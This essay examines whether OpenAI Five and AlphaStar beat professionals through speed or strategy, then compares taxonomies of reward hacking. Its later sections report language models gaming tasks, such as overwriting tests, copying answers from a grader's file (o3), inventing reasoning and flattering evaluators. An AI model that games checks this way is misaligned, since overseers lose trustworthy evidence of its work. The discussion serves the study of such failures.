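*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the final version had a slightly longer delay. The game ran for another four frames while the network computed its response to each observation, so the program responded 5 to 8 frames after an event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. The researchers did this partly to bring the program closer to human speed and partly to save computing power. They give 250 milliseconds as a typical human reaction time.

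That comparison understates the program's speed advantage over its human opponents. The 250 milliseconds come from controlled experiments, and Berner and colleagues concede that people probably react more slowly during a game of Dota. In a fight, a player has to pick out the important event from many others, decide what to do, and move the mouse to a target. OpenAI Five's 217-millisecond delay covered all of this and stayed the same however chaotic the fight became.

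The program received about 16,000 values at each step, 7.5 times a second. These included the position of each visible unit and its health over the previous 16 steps, or about two seconds. It chose a type of action and, where needed, a target from a list of up to 189 units. For a spell aimed at the ground, it chose from a grid of 81 points around a unit. It could therefore select a unit exactly, but a person with a mouse could aim at the ground more finely.

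Canaan and colleagues describe objections to this arrangement. An article on the website Motherboard called the program's advantages "basically cheating", pointing out that tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice. Some strong spells take a moment to cast, and an opponent who stuns the caster in time can stop them. After the August 2018 matches, the AI researcher Mike Cook, who viewed the project favourably overall, noted that the program interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though its reaction time was nominally close to theirs.

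The interface helps explain this. When an enemy began to cast a spell anywhere on the map, the next observation each of the five copies received included it. Each copy could target the caster without finding it on the screen. Because all five were copies of one network with almost the same information, they could coordinate without communicating. Human teammates also share what they can see of the map, but each looks at only part of it at a time.

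Berner and colleagues acknowledge that people have to click to see much of this information, but they do not believe this significantly biased the comparison with human players. They wanted to study planning rather than vision, and they say that drawing every frame would have taken many times more computing power. They also note that people could get a few small pieces of information that the program never received. These are good reasons for the design, but we can't infer from them how many games the program would have won with a mouse and a screen.

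Other evidence suggests that speed was far from sufficient. In June 2018, the program reacted in 80 milliseconds but was poor at last-hitting, which means landing the blow that kills a minor enemy unit and so earns gold. Last-hitting is largely a matter of timing, yet a professional commentator rated the program at about the level of the median player. The final program could also choose the exact frame on which to act but never learned to use this ability, which shows that an agent doesn't automatically acquire every mechanical skill its interface permits.

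The results against professionals support the same conclusion. In August 2018, after its reaction delay had increased to 200 milliseconds, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the game's main annual tournament. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Its reactions had not become faster in between, so the improvement must have had another source, most likely a larger network and many more months of training. Speed may still have been necessary for the win. The match also allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let one player control several units at once.

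The program's average reaction delay had hardly changed since the previous summer, but Irpan (2019) thought its reactions looked more believable against OG than before, like those of a person with very good mechanical skill, and wondered whether OpenAI had added more delay. This is a reason to be careful about judging fairness by watching a match.

### Public games and the team that won ten times

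From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the program. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, many probably because they were losing. Excluding abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent.

The program's high win rate partly reflects the fact that anyone could play. The 115 people who beat it had an average skill rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat. A year earlier, OpenAI had put a rating of 5,500 at the 99th percentile of players. So the program was far better than the general public, but its win rate is much weaker evidence of how it compared with experts who had time to study it.

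Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and one won ten games in a row, nearly a quarter of the program's losses. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the players spread out along the separate lanes of the map, attacked buildings, and avoided fighting the program's heroes as a group. They killed the minor units marching towards their base before those units arrived, which kept a protective effect on their own buildings active. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, which the program did not handle well. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and the program was slow to defend its ancient once they had exposed it.

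These tactics gave the program few chances to use its fast, coordinated fighting. As with crouching at the edge of the stage in Super Smash Bros., human players found a situation that the agent's practice against copies of itself had not prepared it for. A slower program with the same gaps in its training would presumably have lost too, so the ten defeats are better evidence about the program's decisions than about its reflexes.

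N0tail, one of the OG players, had expected something like this. Irpan quotes an interview after the championship match in which N0tail was sure that OG could win at least one of five more games, and thought the team would start to win very reliably over fifty games. Cook had similarly warned in 2018, when the program was still losing to professionals, that its strength in a few parts of the game, such as team fights, could make people overestimate how good it was at the rest.

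## Did AlphaStar beat StarCraft professionals by strategy or by speed?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, raised a similar worry that strength in fights was hiding weaker play elsewhere. The evidence is better in this case because DeepMind released replays, which list every command each side gave, so outsiders could check how fast the program played. The replays suggest that AlphaStar made good strategic decisions but was also faster in battle than its human opponents, and that its speed probably affected the results. A later version with stricter limits was still better than nearly all human players.

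### Ten wins and a loss

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources with worker units, spends them on buildings and an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling units in battle "micro". They choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from replays of their games. It then improved through reinforcement learning in a league of agents that played each other. On 12 December 2018 it won all five games against Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO. TLO specialised in Zerg but played as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar won all five games against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

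DeepMind kept the December results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, when MaNa played a new version live and won. The earlier agents had received data about every visible unit on the map at once. The new version had to move a camera, as a person does, and got only about one screen's worth of information at a time.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results, gave the program's average speed as 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also reported that the average delay between observation and action was 350 milliseconds, and that the camera version was almost as strong as the other version on an internal leaderboard. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than its click rate, reaction times or direct access to the game's data.

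Many viewers disagreed. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, compared some of AlphaStar's flanking moves to those of bots that play at inhuman speed. The fourth game against MaNa became the best-known example. AlphaStar tended to build Stalkers, basic ranged units that can "blink" a short distance. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. Irpan (2019) describes how AlphaStar wore down the Immortals until none were left and could make hit-and-run attacks with three groups of Stalkers at once.

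Irpan suspects that building so many Stalkers may only work for a player with superhuman micro. If so, strategy and speed are hard to separate. An agent that controls Stalkers extremely well is right to build more of them, but a person who copied its army would probably lose. MaNa said after the broadcast that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's play, and that it won because of its mechanics.

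### Why the averages misled

TLO's 678 APM overstated his speed because he used rapid-fire hot keys, which register many actions that do little or nothing. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note explaining this and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than those of both players.

The comparison with MaNa was misleading too. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined the second of their games. MaNa looks faster than AlphaStar both on average (about 270 APM against about 180) and in their fastest five seconds (615 APM against 495).

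But MaNa reached his peak actions per minute (APM) early in the game by rapidly switching his selection between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving them orders. When Korzekwa added similar pointless inputs to his own play against the game's built-in AI, his average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he did about as well as before.

AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. It kept its units together as they moved into MaNa's base, concentrated their fire on the most vulnerable defenders, and lifted others off the ground to disable them. Once most of MaNa's army was dead, it attacked his workers.

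### How fast people play in battle

For a fairer comparison, Korzekwa needed to know how fast professionals are during fights. He asked StarCraft fans on Reddit which players were exceptionally fast, and found 51 replays of tournament games involving them. He analysed 15, excluding files that no longer opened and games that repeated players, maps or match-ups he already had.

For each player, Korzekwa recorded the three highest five-second peaks in APM, then watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He also recorded two to four other five-second periods of combat. He used similar measurements for AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

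The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but usually peaked at around 200 to 350 in combat. A few combat peaks were much higher, but these tended to include repeated clicks or orders to produce new units, so Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM through fighting alone. One player won a game without a recorded combat peak above 215 APM.

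Raw APM figures are hard to interpret. In one burst, Serral, then the top player, sustained 600 APM for ten seconds, or 100 actions, but about a third of them came from holding down a key to turn a batch of larvae into soldiers. This made the burst much easier than 100 separate, accurate clicks.

AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions per minute (APM) or more in every win over MaNa. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat, and six in which it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. He saw no repeated clicking in these bursts, and AlphaStar never missed a target.

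Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in this analysis. He was not an expert player and judged for himself what counted as combat. The software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when each measurement covers only five seconds. That five-second length was somewhat arbitrary, and he may have missed faster players. These errors probably don't explain the gap between AlphaStar and a typical professional, but the gap between AlphaStar and the fastest people is smaller and less certain.

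Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. He also thought this was harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics believed. A reader replying to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* objected that being good at StarCraft largely means working out the right actions very quickly, which professionals take years to learn. That is true of the game, but Korzekwa wanted to know whether AI can make better decisions than people, and we already know that computers are faster.

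### How an agent can save actions for a fight

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed in the December games. According to Irpan, the program could not exceed 600 actions per minute (APM) over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds or 300 over a minute. DeepMind based these limits on human statistics and consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's publisher. The system ignored any actions above the limits.

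In actions rather than rates, the limits were:

- 50 actions in 5 seconds
- 100 actions in 15 seconds
- 160 actions in 30 seconds
- 300 actions in 60 seconds

Suppose these limits apply to every period of the given length, and a ten-second fight breaks out. An agent that has been playing at a steady 300 APM takes 25 actions every five seconds. It is already at the one-minute limit, so it can't speed up, and it gets 50 actions in the fight.

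Another agent has been playing at 120 APM, or 10 actions every five seconds. It can take 50 actions in the first five seconds of the fight. The 15-second limit then leaves it

100 − 50 − 10 = 40 actions

for the next five. It gets 90 actions in the fight, a rate of 540 APM. In the 50 seconds before the fight it took 100 actions, so its average for the whole minute is only 190 APM. The agent with the lower average has 80 percent more actions when they matter most.

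These numbers are close to AlphaStar's in the second game against MaNa. The program didn't need to represent a budget to play like this, because its training rewarded winning, and an extra action usually helps more during a battle than during a quiet spell.

Even under the five-second limit, an agent could take all 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then do nothing for four. Irpan suggested tightening the limits, and perhaps adding a per-second limit, to find out whether AlphaStar would learn stronger strategies when it could no longer rely on its Stalkers.

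### Did spam clicking force the limits up?

Boing Boing summarises an explanation that another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, proposed for the loose limits. AlphaStar began by imitating people, who often click far more than they need to, and it picked up the habit. Under a strict limit, the useless clicks would have used up much of its allowance. Pietikäinen thought that DeepMind had therefore been forced to raise the limit, and that AlphaStar had then learned strategies that depended on superhuman bursts of clicking.

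Part of this is correct. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, confirmed that the agents often repeated commands such as "move", a habit they had learned from people. But DeepMind could instead have removed useless clicks from the replays before training, or given the agent a tiny penalty for each click.

The argument's claims that AlphaStar wasted clicks and that it won battles with superhuman bursts of them are also in tension. Any wasted clicks made its raw APM overstate its real speed, but to win with those bursts it had to use its clicks effectively, which means it had stopped wasting them, at least when fighting. Both claims could be true at different stages of training or in different parts of a game, but then DeepMind could have lowered the limit again once the agent had learned to use its actions well.

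Pietikäinen put AlphaStar's bursts at more than 1,000 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. Irpan reported that viewers saw 900 and even 1,500 on screen. Korzekwa measured five-second peaks that were mostly around half as high. The figures differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. Ten actions in 0.4 seconds is 1,500 APM, but adds only 120 to a five-second average.

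The counting methods also differed. The game's own APM display counts some actions more than once, while DeepMind's limits counted each of the agent's actions once. If the limits worked, AlphaStar could not have taken more than 50 actions in five seconds, or 600 APM, so a reading of 1,000 APM over five seconds must include some double counting. Korzekwa used separate software that left out some kinds of action and divided each game into fixed five-second blocks, so a burst that fell across two blocks would have looked slower in both.

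### Stricter limits and the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on Europe's public ladder, which matches players of similar skill. It played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part. DeepMind (2019) reported in October that this version used the in-game camera and had stronger limits on its actions, which DeepMind had set with TLO's help.

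*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives a new limit of 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. That is 264 APM, less than half the 600 APM that the December agents could reach over five seconds. Because the limit uses only this one window, an agent also gains no extra actions by waiting longer than five seconds, but it could still take all 22 actions in a single second.

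This version also learned from human replays, so the habit of spam clicking can't have ruled out a strict limit. The researchers found that the limit did not weaken an agent trained only by imitation. But the limit didn't count duplicates, so at least some repeated clicks didn't use up the agent's allowance. Pietikäinen may have been right about the problem but wrong that DeepMind couldn't solve it.

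The final version played 30 ranked games as each race and won 61 of the 90. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the top league, and put AlphaStar above 99.8 percent of ranked players on the European server. They were below TLO's average rating of 6,336. Vinyals and colleagues note that the trial didn't measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

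TLO, a co-author of the paper, judged that the new version felt "very fair" and that its control was excellent but no longer seemed superhuman. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) is more critical. In the published Protoss games, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than its opponents, 200 against 247, but had a higher effective APM, 182 against 154. At one point, an opponent had an APM of 461 but an effective APM of 48, while both figures were 221 for AlphaStar.

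The average effective rates understate AlphaStar's advantage. People used about half of their actions to move the camera, while AlphaStar used about a third. After adjusting for this, Liu estimated that AlphaStar took 58 percent more useful actions per minute. The camera also restricted AlphaStar less than it restricts a person, because AlphaStar could see and select its own units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this but say the agent did not seem to exploit it.

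Human players reached higher peak speeds than AlphaStar. When playing Protoss, AlphaStar peaked at 587 effective actions per minute (APM), compared with 1,814 for humans, and humans also peaked higher with the other races. But people can hold down a key to repeat an order, so very high human peaks may have little to do with fighting.

### Strength under different speed limits

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under several speed limits and rated each one in 11,000 games against a set of other agents. They used a simplified setup with shorter training, a single map and only Protoss. On this scale, the strongest built-in AI that doesn't cheat is rated 603.

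| Limit compared with the ladder version | Actions per minute | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on actions per minute (APM) made almost no difference, and even an agent restricted to about 26 APM was far stronger than the built-in AI. That agent must have been making good decisions, because it had few chances to win through speed.

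More surprisingly, agents with looser limits were weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent more of their training refining battle tactics and less learning varied strategies. This fits Irpan's suspicion that Stalker micro was a crutch.

The 200 percent limit allows 44 actions in five seconds, close to the 50 that the December agents had. The test is good evidence that AlphaStar could play well without great speed, but it doesn't show how the December games would have gone under the stricter limit. The agents in the test played other programs, which can also control many units precisely. A person can't, so a speed advantage that matters little between two programs could still decide a game against a professional such as MaNa.

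Older bots, however, provide evidence that speed was not enough without good decisions. Some took tens of thousands of actions per minute, yet according to Vinyals and colleagues none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur.

### Why did AlphaStar lose in January?

In the live game, MaNa harassed AlphaStar's base with a flying transport that moved in and out of view. AlphaStar responded by sending its whole army back and forth. It also kept relying on basic units instead of developing more advanced ones, which MaNa considered its main weakness.

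Korzekwa considers three explanations: the camera, too little training, and flaws that the earlier agents may have shared. He favours the first two. The live agent seemed to handle events on opposite sides of the map less well and to split its army less readily, as one would expect if it could no longer see everything at once. Vinyals and colleagues later found that a camera weakened agents trained only by imitation, which beat the built-in AI in 87 percent of games with the camera and 96 percent without it.

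The live agent had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa points out that the agents that beat TLO had about as much training as the live agent, and they lost 94 percent of their league games against the agents that beat MaNa.

However, DeepMind had rated the camera version above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard, roughly level with the agents that beat MaNa. If that rating is right, neither the camera nor the shorter training had weakened it much. But the rating came from games against other agents, so the camera version could easily have had a weakness that none of them had learned to exploit.

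That makes the third explanation more plausible than Korzekwa allows, and his own account of the ladder games also supports it. In replays that people believed were of AlphaStar, it trapped itself inside its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks, and stuck with failing tactics. The final ladder version had trained for 44 days. It also used a camera, but that doesn't obviously explain why it would block its own exit.

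One game isn't conclusive, especially since MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar and had some idea of what to expect. A rematch against the December agents, with MaNa using the same harassment, would have better tested whether they had the same flaw.

### Later StarCraft II agents

*SCC* (Wang, Song et al., 2020) describes a program that used AlphaStar's main ideas with much less computing power. In June 2020 it beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Both players said its unit control could still improve, and they were more impressed by how it built up its economy, expanded and kept harassing them. This is some of the best evidence that a learning agent can outplay professionals in more than unit control.

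But the program had no camera restriction and read the game's data directly. Reinforcement learning also raised its average from 250 to about 400 APM and its peaks from under 600 to under 1,000. Wang and colleagues call these rates comparable to those of top human players. They don't separate combat from other play, so their comparison has the same problem as DeepMind's first one.

More recent work has used language models. In *AVA* (2025), a small panel, ranging from a professional to a novice, rated agents without knowing which type they were watching. They thought the agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the game's mechanics much more, and played less like people, than the agents based on a model that handles both images and text.

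*JEV-Star* (2026) combines a fast controller with GPT-6, which does the planning. Together they won all four completed games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest. Without GPT-6, the controller reached the 20-minute limit without winning. Four games are too few to estimate a win rate, and AlphaStar could usually beat the strongest of these opponents after imitation learning alone. But the comparison changes the planning while keeping the same controller, which nobody could do with AlphaStar's games against MaNa.

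A slow player isn't necessarily a good strategist, either. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, a test on the original StarCraft, recent language models played at about 8 to 26 actions per minute (APM), and none got beyond beginner level.

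## How are these behaviours classified?

AlphaStar's fast fighting and the CoastRunners boat's circling both produced scores that were easy to misread, but they need different fixes. Better point values could have led the boat to go round the course, whereas AlphaStar was already rewarded for winning, which is what DeepMind wanted. Researchers have proposed several ways of classifying such cases. These mostly address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

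Classifying these behaviours is useful if they have shared causes rather than each being one designer's mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out practical research problems, argues that wrong objectives do come from general causes that make the right objective hard to choose, so work on one cause could help with many tasks.

### Is the flaw in the reward or the environment?

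Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by where the flaw lies. Sometimes the reward is wrong, and the agent scores highly through behaviour that the scoring rules allow. In other cases the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a glitch or lacks a constraint, so the agent can bypass the challenge. The repair is to rewrite the reward in the first case and to fix bugs or add rules to the environment in the second.

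Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two classes "fuzzy". When the hide-and-seek agents ran away with a wall, the researchers both enclosed the playground and penalised leaving it, so the case fits either class. The StarCraft agents that left the battle area, and so let the game's built-in AI fight for them, count as an environment case because the developers changed the area's boundary. If the developers had instead penalised the agents for letting the AI take over, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the behaviour as an exploit of the reward. The number of cases in each class would therefore partly reflect which fixes developers found convenient.

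An electronics experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without giving it any capacitors. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but it was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues list this as an environment case. Bird and Layzell also blame the scoring, which rewarded amplifiers even if their output was noise and sampled the signal for only 2 milliseconds. Either shielding the circuit or sampling for longer might have prevented this result.

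### What did the designers get wrong?

Krakovna and colleagues instead group these behaviours by cause. They attribute the boat's circling to a badly designed shaping reward, and the flipped Lego block to an incomplete description of the outcome. A fuller description would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A reward learned from people can also be wrong, either because people misjudged what they saw, as with the robot hand in front of the camera, or because the learned reward generalises poorly. The remaining causes are simulator bugs and reward tampering.

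Their example of a bug is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem was a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and that real tasks rest on similar assumptions. For example, the designer of a traffic-routing system might assume, without ever thinking about it, that the infrastructure has no security holes. On this view, a bug and an incomplete description are closely related mistakes, because in both the designer overlooked something about the world or the goal.

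*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists six sources of reward hacking, several of them illustrated with an office-cleaning robot:

- **Partially observed goals:** the reward depends on imperfect perception. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- **Complicated systems:** a more complex agent with more strategies available is more likely to have some workable hack.
- **Abstract rewards:** judging an abstract goal may take a learned model, which unusual inputs can fool.
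- **Goodhart's law:** a proxy tracks the goal until something optimises it strongly. A robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.
- **Feedback loops:** part of the objective reinforces itself, as when an advertising system displays popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- **Environmental embedding:** a physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent may be able to interfere with it.

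These categories overlap. The paper calls feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law, and "complicated systems" is a reason loopholes are likely rather than a kind of loophole. The list is probably more useful as a checklist before training than as a way to classify cases afterwards.

### How do a proxy and its goal come apart?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal. The paper has no examples from games, but they are easy to find.

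**Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the simplest model, the measured score *M* is the true quality *G* plus random error. Suppose a laboratory trains many agents and picks the one with the best average over a few games. If skill and luck are both normally distributed, the winner's expected lead in skill is

lead in score × (variance of skill) ÷ (variance of skill + variance of luck).

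If the variances of skill and luck are equal, an agent that scored 400 points above average should be only 200 above average in a rematch. Playing four times as many games would cut the variance of luck to a quarter and raise the expected lead in skill to 320. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is also the mildest form, since the top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it seems the easiest to overcome, because statistical methods can correct for it.

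**Extremal.** Very high scores may occur only in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. Among people trying to win a boat race, those who hit more targets may well race better too. The circling boat scored more than anyone can by finishing the course normally, and at that level the score was unrelated to racing. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this change of regime from an insufficient model, which was roughly right only where there was data. The imitation of Doom had an insufficient model because it had learned only from random play.

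In **causal** cases, somebody raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. The NetHack agent did this when it made the Oracle's symbol appear by eating a yellow mold, without going near the Oracle.

In **adversarial** cases, another party with different goals exploits the proxy. The organisers of the NetHack contest wanted programs that could play the whole game, but entrants also wanted to rank highly, which favoured staying near the surface. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

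It is less clear whether a learning agent counts as another party. In a cobra effect, an incentive shifts somebody's goals towards the metric. Training does this more thoroughly than any bounty, since a new agent has no earlier goals to compete with the reward. If training counts as such an incentive, nearly every case of reward hacking is adversarial, and the label distinguishes very little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the word more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and describes the language models in its experiments as not powerful enough to do so. The narrower use seems better for games, because nothing suggests that the boat's policy represented the scoring system as something to manipulate.

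Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together, and that a cobra effect can work through any of the other three. "Adversarial" therefore identifies who is acting on the proxy, while the other labels describe how the proxy stops tracking the goal.

None of these labels shows how much damage results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. A bug in Q\*bert illustrates such an error, since it was worth so many points that a search for the highest score would favour it over any improvement in play.

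### Seven cases compared

The table applies the classifications of Dharna and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Manheim and Garrabrant, in that order. Many placements are judgements that a reader could reasonably dispute.

| Case | Location | Cause | Source of the problem | Form of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat circles | Reward | Shaping reward | Goodhart's law | Extremal |
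| Robot arm flips the Lego block | Reward | Incomplete description | Goodhart's law | Causal or extremal |
| Robot hand hovers before the camera | Reward | Faulty human feedback | Partially observed goal | Causal |
| Hiders run away with a wall | Environment or reward | Incomplete description | Complicated system | Extremal |
| Q\*bert program triggers a scoring bug | Environment | Bug | Complicated system | Extremal |
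| Evolved program deletes the answer files | Environment | Tampering | Environmental embedding | Causal |
| AlphaStar wins through fast unit control | Neither | None | None | Extremal, at most |

The regressional form is missing because luck can inflate a score without the agent exploiting anything.

The robot hand is harder to classify than its table row suggests. Dharna and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the reward. But *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) classes interference with the observations used to determine a reward as tampering, which could describe a hand that blocks the view. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list "camera-angle hacks" as exploits of the environment. The repair doesn't settle the question, because it added depth cues to the scene to improve the human judgements that produced the reward.

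### Where do wins by speed belong?

AlphaStar's row is nearly empty because the agent was rewarded for winning, exploited no known bug, and did not tamper with the scoring. Dharna and colleagues mention it among the successes of reinforcement learning. The only problem is if someone concludes from its wins that AlphaStar made better decisions than its opponents.

Manheim and Garrabrant come closest to describing this when they discuss a metric with several causes, only some of which relate to the goal. As an invented example, suppose a player's strength is the sum of points for decisions and mechanics, and every professional has between 45 and 55 points for mechanics. A professional with a strength of 110 must then have between 55 and 65 points for decisions, but a program with 80 points for mechanics would need only 30 for decisions to reach the same total. Strength is a good guide to decisions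 among people because their mechanics are similar, but not for a player whose mechanics are far outside the human range.

This explains why the inference fails, but the case fits the definition of a Goodhart effect only loosely. Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect by the optimiser's intended goal. If DeepMind's goal in training was an agent that wins, the proxy and the goal were the same, so by this definition there was no Goodhart effect.

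A third location for the flaw, the conditions of measurement, would deal with this better. These are the circumstances that produce a score people use as evidence, such as how fast each side can act, what it can see, and whether opponents have time to adapt. The flaw lies here when the agent did what its reward favoured and the game worked properly, but something other than the intended skill could decide the result. The remedy is to change the conditions and measure again, or to make a narrower claim. DeepMind changed the conditions when it tightened AlphaStar's speed limit for the public ladder. The agent still had to win, and the rules of StarCraft stayed the same.

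AlphaStar's December wins were good evidence that a program could beat MaNa under the agreed limits, but much weaker evidence that it had a better strategy. Because the match conditions were adequate for the first claim but not the second, the case is hard to describe as a broken environment, even though Dharna and colleagues' environment class includes constraints that designers left implicit and a speed limit could count as one. It also differs from the case of the StarCraft agents that ran out of the battle area, which hadn't done the fighting they were supposed to learn, whatever anyone wanted to conclude from the result.

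This boundary is fuzzy too. If developers train an agent specifically to demonstrate strategy, a loose speed limit is also a mistake in the specification.

### What do newer classifications add?

Most recent taxonomies are about language models. The person who sees a language model cheat often doesn't know what reward it received in training, a problem that seldom arose in games. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, therefore separates two things that share the name. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, as happened with the boat. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task that somebody has given it in words, for example by overwriting the tests for its own code.

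The two often coincide, but the essay argues that task gaming can have other causes, such as training on documents about reward hacking. If so, fixing the training reward would not always remove it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking during training from specification gaming in deployment.

Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking by what the model exploits. At the feature level, the model adds things evaluators tend to like, such as length or flattery. At the representation level, it skips the intended work, for example by guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. It can also exploit its evaluator's blind spots, or tamper with its environment by rewriting tests or logs. This scheme divides reward hacking more finely than the schemes made for games.

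They also present these levels as escalating with capability, but the older cases don't support that as a general rule. The program that deleted the answer files belongs at the highest level, yet random changes and selection produced it. Easy access to the files may matter as much as capability.

Having more categories doesn't necessarily make behaviours easier to classify. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) has six, including "specification gaming" and "proxy optimization", and the boat example fits both. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, distinguish 54 kinds of exploit in coding tasks. Some of these, such as code that passes its checks but is badly written or has far too many comments, are absent from the game-based schemes. About 39 percent of their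 examples involved more than one kind, most often changing the tests and targeting particular test cases. A language model generated the examples from the taxonomy, so this figure doesn't show how often the categories overlap in ordinary use.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses rules to sort exploits into six categories, based on logs of what an agent read, wrote and ran. If an exploit fits several categories, a fixed rule picks the main one. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found 3 that the rules had wrongly flagged, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. The rules make the sorting repeatable, but Thaman warns that they may miss new kinds of exploit.

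More usefully, Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a log for certain records. It found a file intended for the grader and copied the answers. The output was correct but didn't show that o3 could do the search. When Thaman removed access to the file, o3 solved the task honestly. As with AlphaStar's wins, the result was genuine, and changing the conditions made it more informative. The exposed file was also an ordinary flaw in the environment.

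The choice of categories affects estimates of how common these behaviours are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining different mechanisms, such as exploiting a learned reward and manipulating the software that runs a test, into a single rate. It recommends that researchers also report whether the agent could inspect the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

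## When is an exploit a failure, and when is it skill?

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's to put pressure on it. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the research team, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players were so shocked they suspected the program's operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players now consider the move reasonable.

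Move 37 and the box surfing in hide-and-seek both emerged because training strengthened whatever led to more reward, whether or not a person had ever thought of it. Dharna and colleagues make this point about breakthroughs and exploits in general, so knowing how an agent found a behaviour doesn't tell us whether it is a breakthrough or an exploit.

### Does it break a written rule?

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1967) argued in *What Is a Game?* that nobody can really win a game without playing it, or play it without obeying its rules. A golfer who lies about the score may get the trophy but hasn't won. The view that a game consists only of its written rules is called formalism.

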